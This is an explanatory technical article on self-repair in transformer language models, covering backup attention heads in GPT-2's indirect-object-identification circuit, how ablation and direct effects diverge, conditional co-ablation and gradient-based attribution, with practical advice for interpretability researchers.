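They also applied the method to the IOI task in GPT-2 Small, using two of the name movers as the core. Seven of the ten heads in later layers responded linearly, all with negative slopes. The slope of L10H7, the copy-suppression head, was −0.89, seven times as steep as the next. Wang and colleagues had listed five of the other six as backups. L10H1, one of the backups whose ablation effect barely changed in the study by Vaidyanathan and colleagues, did not measurably respond here either. L11H10 responded nonlinearly, but its response became linear once the researchers controlled L10H7 along with the name movers.

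A head with a negative slope can still favour the correct answer overall. Suppose a backup contributes 0.05 in the intact model: 0.13 of its own and −0.08 from its response to the name movers. It counts as a counterweight even though it slightly favours the correct name. "Fixed opposition" accurately describes the head's response to the signal but can mislead about its total contribution. The eight backups' combined contribution was already positive before the ablation.

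The evidence for the straight line is also narrower than the general claim, because most of it comes from one true-or-false task, measured at a single answer token. Ahmad and colleagues chose units whose weights promote or suppress readable words for truth and falsehood, so the ratio of 52 to 16 may not hold for other units. They tested the lines on doses between those used for fitting. This shows that the response is smooth, but a slightly curved line predicted the same doses better. Beyond dose −1, the response levels off and the straight line no longer fits.

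Rushing and Nanda concluded that no single mechanism is likely to explain self-repair, and the dose study does not overturn that. It gives good evidence that many compensating components respond steadily to a signal instead of switching on only after damage. But a straight-line response does not identify the mechanism behind it. Copy suppression, backup attention and opposing neurons could all produce one, since any smooth response looks nearly straight over a limited range. Normalization is also a separate source of repair when researchers delete a component, although it explained at most 4.5% of the compensation after the dose study's swaps.

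### Why models might compensate

Models normally run with all their components in place, so it isn't obvious why training would prepare them for ablation. Rushing and Nanda suggest that self-repair may be a by-product of how models build predictions. Under the iterative inference hypothesis, the residual stream holds a provisional prediction at every layer, and each layer reduces the remaining error. Several heads may be able to do the same job, such as copying a name. The residual stream carries a signal that the job is needed, and the first head to respond does the job and adds a signal that it is done. If a researcher ablates that head, the stream still signals that the job is needed, and a later head can do it instead.

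This hypothesis predicts that some heads should become less active when their own output is already in the residual stream. Rushing and Nanda tested this by adding a head's output to its own input and running the model again. The direct effect of head L21H1 in GPT-2 Medium fell as they added more of its output. They call such heads self-repressing. The direct effect of other heads rose, and some heads showed a mixture of both, so the hypothesis fits only some heads.

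The backup heads provide more support. They also copy names on ordinary text, where nothing has been ablated, so they do more than stand in for the name movers. When Rushing and Nanda gave them the residual stream that the name movers normally read, they began copying names in the IOI task too, which fits the idea that both groups respond to the same signal. However, this test amounts to zeroing everything between the two groups, which is itself a large disruption.

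Rushing and Nanda report anecdotally that two common kinds of attention head do not seem to be repaired. Previous-token heads pass on information about the preceding token, and induction heads use it to continue repeated sequences, so that after "A B … A" they predict "B". Rushing and Nanda suggest that these tasks may be so basic that the model has particular heads dedicated to them. For previous-token heads, though, the apparent lack of repair may come from how it is measured, since these heads mainly supply information to other heads and have little direct effect to repair.

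Later layers also partly cancel earlier ones when nothing has been ablated. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (Patrawala, Feng and colleagues, 2026) compared what different layers write to the residual stream on about 100,000 tokens of text. In five of seven model families (Llama 3, OLMo, Mistral, Gemma and Qwen2), each layer's output tended to point partly against that of the layer just before it, with an average cosine of about −0.2. For two outputs of equal length, this means that the second cancels a fifth of the first. Layers further apart showed no such pattern. The effect was strongest in the first two-thirds of the layers, and in OLMo it emerged during pretraining.

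To check that the next layer was responding to the earlier one, Patrawala and colleagues scaled the earlier layer's output up and down. The next layer's opposition changed almost in proportion. When they removed the output entirely, the next layer often wrote in the same direction as the missing output, especially early in the model. Ahmad and colleagues found a similar linear pattern for single neurons, including the switch from opposition to support.

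The later layer cancels some directions almost completely and strengthens others. Patrawala and colleagues propose that one layer writes several candidate interpretations and the next uses more context to remove the wrong ones, but they did not test this. Their proposal would fit the iterative inference hypothesis and make some self-repair a consequence of ordinary error correction. But it cannot be the general cause of self-repair, because the pattern was absent from GPT-2, where researchers first found the effect.

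## How self-repair changes the reading of ablation and direct-effect results

A component's direct effect measures what it contributes when the model runs normally, and its ablation effect measures what the model loses without it. Self-repair makes these two measures differ, and Rushing and Nanda point out that it is then unclear which one is the component's true effect. If the model fully repairs the loss of a head with a large direct effect, the head could count as irrelevant, because the output doesn't depend on it, or as important, because it normally contributes a lot to the output.

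The choice of measure depends on the researcher's goal. Explaining how GPT-2 Small normally arrives at "Mary" requires the direct effects, which identify the name movers as the main source. A researcher who wants to remove the behaviour needs the ablation effects, because they show that disabling the name movers is not enough. Using both measures narrows down a component's role but usually leaves more than one possible interpretation.

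| Direct effect | Ablation effect | Possible readings |
|---|---|---|
| High | High | The component supplies the answer, and the rest of the model cannot fully replace it. |
| High | Low | Other components or the final normalization make up for the loss, or later components were already cancelling the contribution. |
| Low | High | Later components need information from this one, or the ablation disrupted the model in some other way. |
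| Low | Low | The component is irrelevant to the task, or it is a dormant backup, or other components supply the same information to later layers. |

### Interchangeable components

Suppose two components together contribute 1 logit to a model's output, and either can supply all of it if the other is removed. Removing one leaves the output unchanged, but removing both eliminates the whole logit. If each normally supplies half, both have a high direct effect and a low ablation effect. If one normally supplies everything while the other stays inactive, the inactive one scores low on both measures and looks irrelevant.

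Edin, Christensen and colleagues (2025), in *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation*, compare self-repair to a firing squad, an example from the computer scientist Judea Pearl. Two soldiers shoot a prisoner, and either shot would be fatal. Stopping one soldier does not save the prisoner, so a test that stops one at a time makes it look as if neither caused the death.

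Partial overlap is easier to find in real models. Vaidyanathan and colleagues ablated early MLP layers in GPT-2 Small on a task where the model must name a later year than the one in the prompt. They measured how much higher the model scored valid years than invalid ones. Ablating MLP layer 1 lowered this difference by 0.374 logits and ablating layer 2 lowered it by 0.517, but ablating both lowered it by 1.107. The two separate effects add up to 0.891, about a fifth less than the joint effect.

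### Why many circuits may survive self-repair

Rushing and Nanda think the problem is less serious for circuit research than it first appears. To find a circuit, researchers only need to know which components matter, not exactly how much. Ablation can still show this because a few components matter far more than the rest and repair on general text is incomplete. If one head contributes 2 logits and another 0.1, repairing 70% of the first head's contribution still leaves an ablation effect of 0.6 logits, six times the second head's contribution.

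Earlier pruning work supports the claim that importance is uneven. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (2026) describes a translation model with 48 heads. Ablating one head at a time caused a substantial drop for 17 heads, a moderate drop for 13 and a minimal drop for 18. These results alone cannot show that the last 18 are unimportant, because some may have backups. The same researchers got better evidence by removing many heads together, which kept 92% of the model's performance with only 17% of its heads.

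Rushing and Nanda caution that components near the cutoff may end up on the wrong side of it if the model repairs some more than others. They also note that repair can be complete or even overcorrect on narrow tasks. This weakens their reassurance considerably, since researchers usually look for circuits on narrow tasks, and the evidence for incomplete repair comes from general text.

They also warn that ablation can put a model into internal states that no input would produce. The model was not trained on such states, so its response may reveal little about how it normally works. Rushing and Nanda first assumed that self-repair was purposeful. After finding that normalization contributes to it, they suggested that many other cases might also be side effects of the intervention.

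### A head's own effect and its interaction with the rest

Vaidyanathan and colleagues' study of the IOI task provides a direct test of whether important heads stay near the top of an ablation ranking. Using normal prompts and counterfactual prompts with three unrelated names, they measured each head's effect on the gap between the two names' scores in two ways:

- They ran the counterfactual prompt and inserted the head's output from the normal prompt. The increase in the gap is the head's own effect, known formally as the pure indirect effect.
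- They ran the normal prompt and inserted the head's output from the counterfactual prompt. The decrease in the gap is the ablation effect, known formally as the natural indirect effect.

The two results differ because the rest of the model is processing a different prompt in each case. Vaidyanathan and colleagues call the difference the interaction:

ablation effect = own effect + interaction

A negative interaction means the head matters less when the rest of the model is also processing the normal prompt, as happens when other heads can supply the same answer. A positive interaction means the head is useful only alongside the others. Most researchers use the second procedure, so their scores combine the two quantities. The table shows the results for five of GPT-2 Small's 144 heads.

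| Head | Role | Own effect | Interaction | Ablation effect | Rank by own effect | Rank by ablation effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| L9H9 | name mover | 2.575 | −2.281 | 0.294 | 1 | 12 |
| L9H6 | name mover | 1.085 | −1.558 | −0.473 | 2 | 142 |
| L10H0 | name mover | 0.821 | −0.443 | 0.378 | 3 | 10 |
| L5H5 | induction | 0.020 | 1.062 | 1.082 | 19 | 2 |
| L3H0 | repeated-name detection | 0.000 | 0.544 | 0.544 | 63 | 5 |

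The original IOI circuit contains 26 heads. If a researcher kept the 26 heads with the highest ablation effects, L9H9 and L10H0 would remain, as Rushing and Nanda's argument implies, but L9H6 would be dropped despite having the second-largest direct effect. Ranking by absolute size would put L9H6 ninth and keep it in the circuit, but its negative score would wrongly suggest that it works against the correct name.

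Ranking heads by their own effect instead misses heads that ranking by ablation effect finds. Nine heads in the circuit detect repeated names, pass on information about the previous token or continue repeated sequences. All nine are in the top 26 by ablation effect, but only L5H5 is in the top 26 by own effect. The other eight provide information that later heads need, and they contribute almost nothing when the rest of the model is processing a prompt without a repeated name.

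The choice of counterfactual also affects how closely the two measures agree. When Vaidyanathan and colleagues swapped the two names instead of using three new ones, the rank correlation rose from 0.509 to 0.919. This closer agreement doesn't make the ranking more complete, because both prompts now contain a repeated name. The comparison therefore no longer tests how the model detects one, and all four induction heads drop out of the top 26 by ablation effect.

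Interactions also affect tests of a finished circuit. Ablating all 26 circuit heads lowered the gap by about 4.75 logits. Ablating the other 118 heads as well raised it by 1.08, so ablating all 144 lowered it by only 3.68. With the circuit intact, ablating those 118 heads lowered the gap by 1.44. Whether the heads outside the circuit help or harm the answer therefore depends on whether the circuit is working.

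### Searching for backups with conditional co-ablation

A fully dormant backup cannot be found by examining components one at a time in an intact model. *Conditional Co-Ablation* proves this with a simple example. Let q be 1 when the main component is present and 0 when it is absent, and let b be the backup's activity:

output = q + (1 − q) × b

While q is 1, the output is 1 whatever the value of b. Ablating the backup therefore does not change the output, and the gradient with respect to b is zero, as it would be for an irrelevant component. The backup affects the output only when q is 0.

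The paper's method therefore ablates every candidate head twice, once in the intact model and once after removing a chosen set of main heads. The score is the increase in the size of the candidate's effect, measured over the model's whole output distribution. If a head's effect grows from 0.02 to 0.10 once the main heads are gone, its score is 0.08. A head whose effect is 0.50 both times is important but scores zero, because it is not a backup for that set.

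With the three name movers as the chosen set, the method found the eight known backups with an AUC of 0.941. The AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen backup scores higher than a randomly chosen other head, so chance is 0.5. The best standard attribution method on the intact model reached 0.665. Freezing LayerNorm raised the new method's AUC to 0.983, mainly because other heads' effects then grew less. With only eight backups among 141 candidates, even a high AUC leaves errors at the top of the list. In the main experiment, four of the top eight heads were known backups.

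The comparison with 0.665 is also uneven, because only the new method uses information about which heads are the name movers. Ranking heads only by their effects after the name movers were removed, which uses the same information, reached 0.758. Another method used no ablation and ranked heads by how closely the size of their output varied with that of the name movers. It reached 0.93, which is possible because the real backups are not fully dormant. However, removing the heads it selected reproduced the effect of removing the known backups less well.

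*Conditional Co-Ablation* also tested whether the new heads make the circuit more complete. A complete circuit should respond to the loss of the name movers as the full model does. Without the backups, the two responses differed by 0.47 logits, and adding the method's top eight heads cut the difference to 0.24. Adding the top eight heads from the ranking based only on effects after removal cut it to 0.18, although only one of those heads was a known backup. A more complete circuit is therefore weak evidence that a method has found the right heads.

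Results beyond this circuit are less convincing. In 12 tests covering four mechanisms in GPT-2 Small, the scores had an average rank correlation of only 0.123 with the repair each head carried out (95% confidence interval 0.047 to 0.201). In eight other models, removing the selected heads along with the main ones did more damage than removing random heads, but a gradient method that used only the intact model did about as well on average.

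The researcher also has to supply the main set, because the method cannot find it. The method still works when some members are missing, and starting with only one name mover gave an AUC of 0.94. Wrong members are a bigger problem, as adding four unrelated heads to the three name movers reduced the AUC to 0.74.

### Why gradients can miss redundancy

Ablating every component separately is slow, so researchers often estimate the effects from gradients. A gradient measures how the output responds to a tiny change in one component alone, and a single backward pass gives the gradients for all components. Edin and colleagues show that these estimates can miss redundancy even within a single attention head.

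An attention head gives each position a score, and the softmax function turns the scores into weights that add up to 1. Suppose the weights are 0.49, 0.49 and 0.02, and the information at the three positions is worth 1, 1 and 0 to the output. The head then contributes 0.98. Removing the first score shifts most of its weight to the second position, so the contribution falls only to about 0.96. Removing the first two scores reduces it to zero.

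The gradient for the score at position j is

sⱼ × Σₖ sₖ(gⱼ − gₖ)

where s is a position's weight and g is how much the output gains per unit of that weight. For the first position this gives 0.49 × [0.49 × (1 − 1) + 0.02 × (1 − 0)], or about 0.01. The gradient is tiny because raising the first score takes weight from a position that is equally useful. Components that help the head find these positions then look unimportant too.

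Edin and colleagues found such cases in every input they examined. Their method, Gradient Interaction Modifications, evens out the attention weights when it computes gradients, which makes interchangeable positions less likely to cancel each other. It also freezes LayerNorm and corrects for double counting where the model multiplies two quantities. On one measure from a circuit-finding benchmark, it averaged 2.13, while the best earlier method with results on every task averaged 1.56. The two methods performed about equally well on the benchmark's other measure.

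In a separate test that traced outputs back to input words, dropping the attention correction usually mattered less than dropping either of the other two changes, so attention redundancy probably explains only part of the improvement. The correction also assumes that an intervention disturbs all interchangeable positions together. Edin and colleagues acknowledge that this assumption is sometimes wrong, and that whether to measure joint or individual effects depends on the causal question.

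Gradients can also make a component look more important than single ablations do. *Hidden Heroes and Gradient Bloats* (2026) found components with high gradient scores in models trained on a sorting task. Removing one reduced accuracy by 3.1% on average, but removing them all together reduced it by 43.8%. The group was therefore important, even though single ablations made the gradient scores look inflated. The paper describes the joint drop as 14 times what the individual results predict, but that figure compares it with the average individual drop instead of the sum of those drops.

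### Practical advice

Rushing and Nanda recommend avoiding zero ablation, which tends to change the size of the residual stream the most and can therefore cause self-repair through normalization. Mean and resample ablation reduce this problem but require a set of reference texts, and Ahmad and colleagues point out that these methods still don't control how much signal they remove.

Comparing several ablation types helps to catch results that depend on the value that replaces the ablated activation. In the search for IOI backup heads, ranking heads by single ablation gave an AUC of 0.603 with zero ablation and 0.753 with mean ablation. Each extra type requires repeating all the runs, and if the results disagree, the comparison doesn't show which type is right.

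Rushing and Nanda also suggest freezing LayerNorm, which prevents its rescaling from being mistaken for compensation by other components. But the frozen model no longer computes its output in the normal way, so it is best to report the unfrozen result as well.

Their third suggestion is path patching, which changes only what a component sends along a chosen route. This disturbs the model less and keeps the component's different roles separate. But large models can have billions of connections, and testing each one takes a separate run. Path patching also cannot show what would happen if the whole component failed.

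Showing the spread across tokens or prompts keeps an average from hiding opposite effects. For 22 of the 26 heads in the IOI circuit, the standard deviation of the head's own effect across prompts was larger than the average. With 1,000 prompts, the confidence interval around such an average can still be narrow, which makes the head look more consistent than it is. Reporting the spread takes little extra computation but makes it harder to sum up a head in one number.

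Ablating groups of heads can reveal redundancy that single ablations miss, but the number of possible groups grows quickly with group size. GPT-2 Small's 144 heads form 10,296 pairs and 487,344 groups of three, so researchers need some idea of which heads to group. Larger ablations also push the model further from its normal states, so comparing the result with ablations of random groups of the same size helps distinguish redundancy from general damage.

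Finally, reporting direct and ablation effects together keeps researchers from dismissing a repaired component as irrelevant. The direct effects take little extra computation because they come from the intact run. A head that scores low on both measures could still be a dormant backup, so researchers need a group ablation before they can rule it out.
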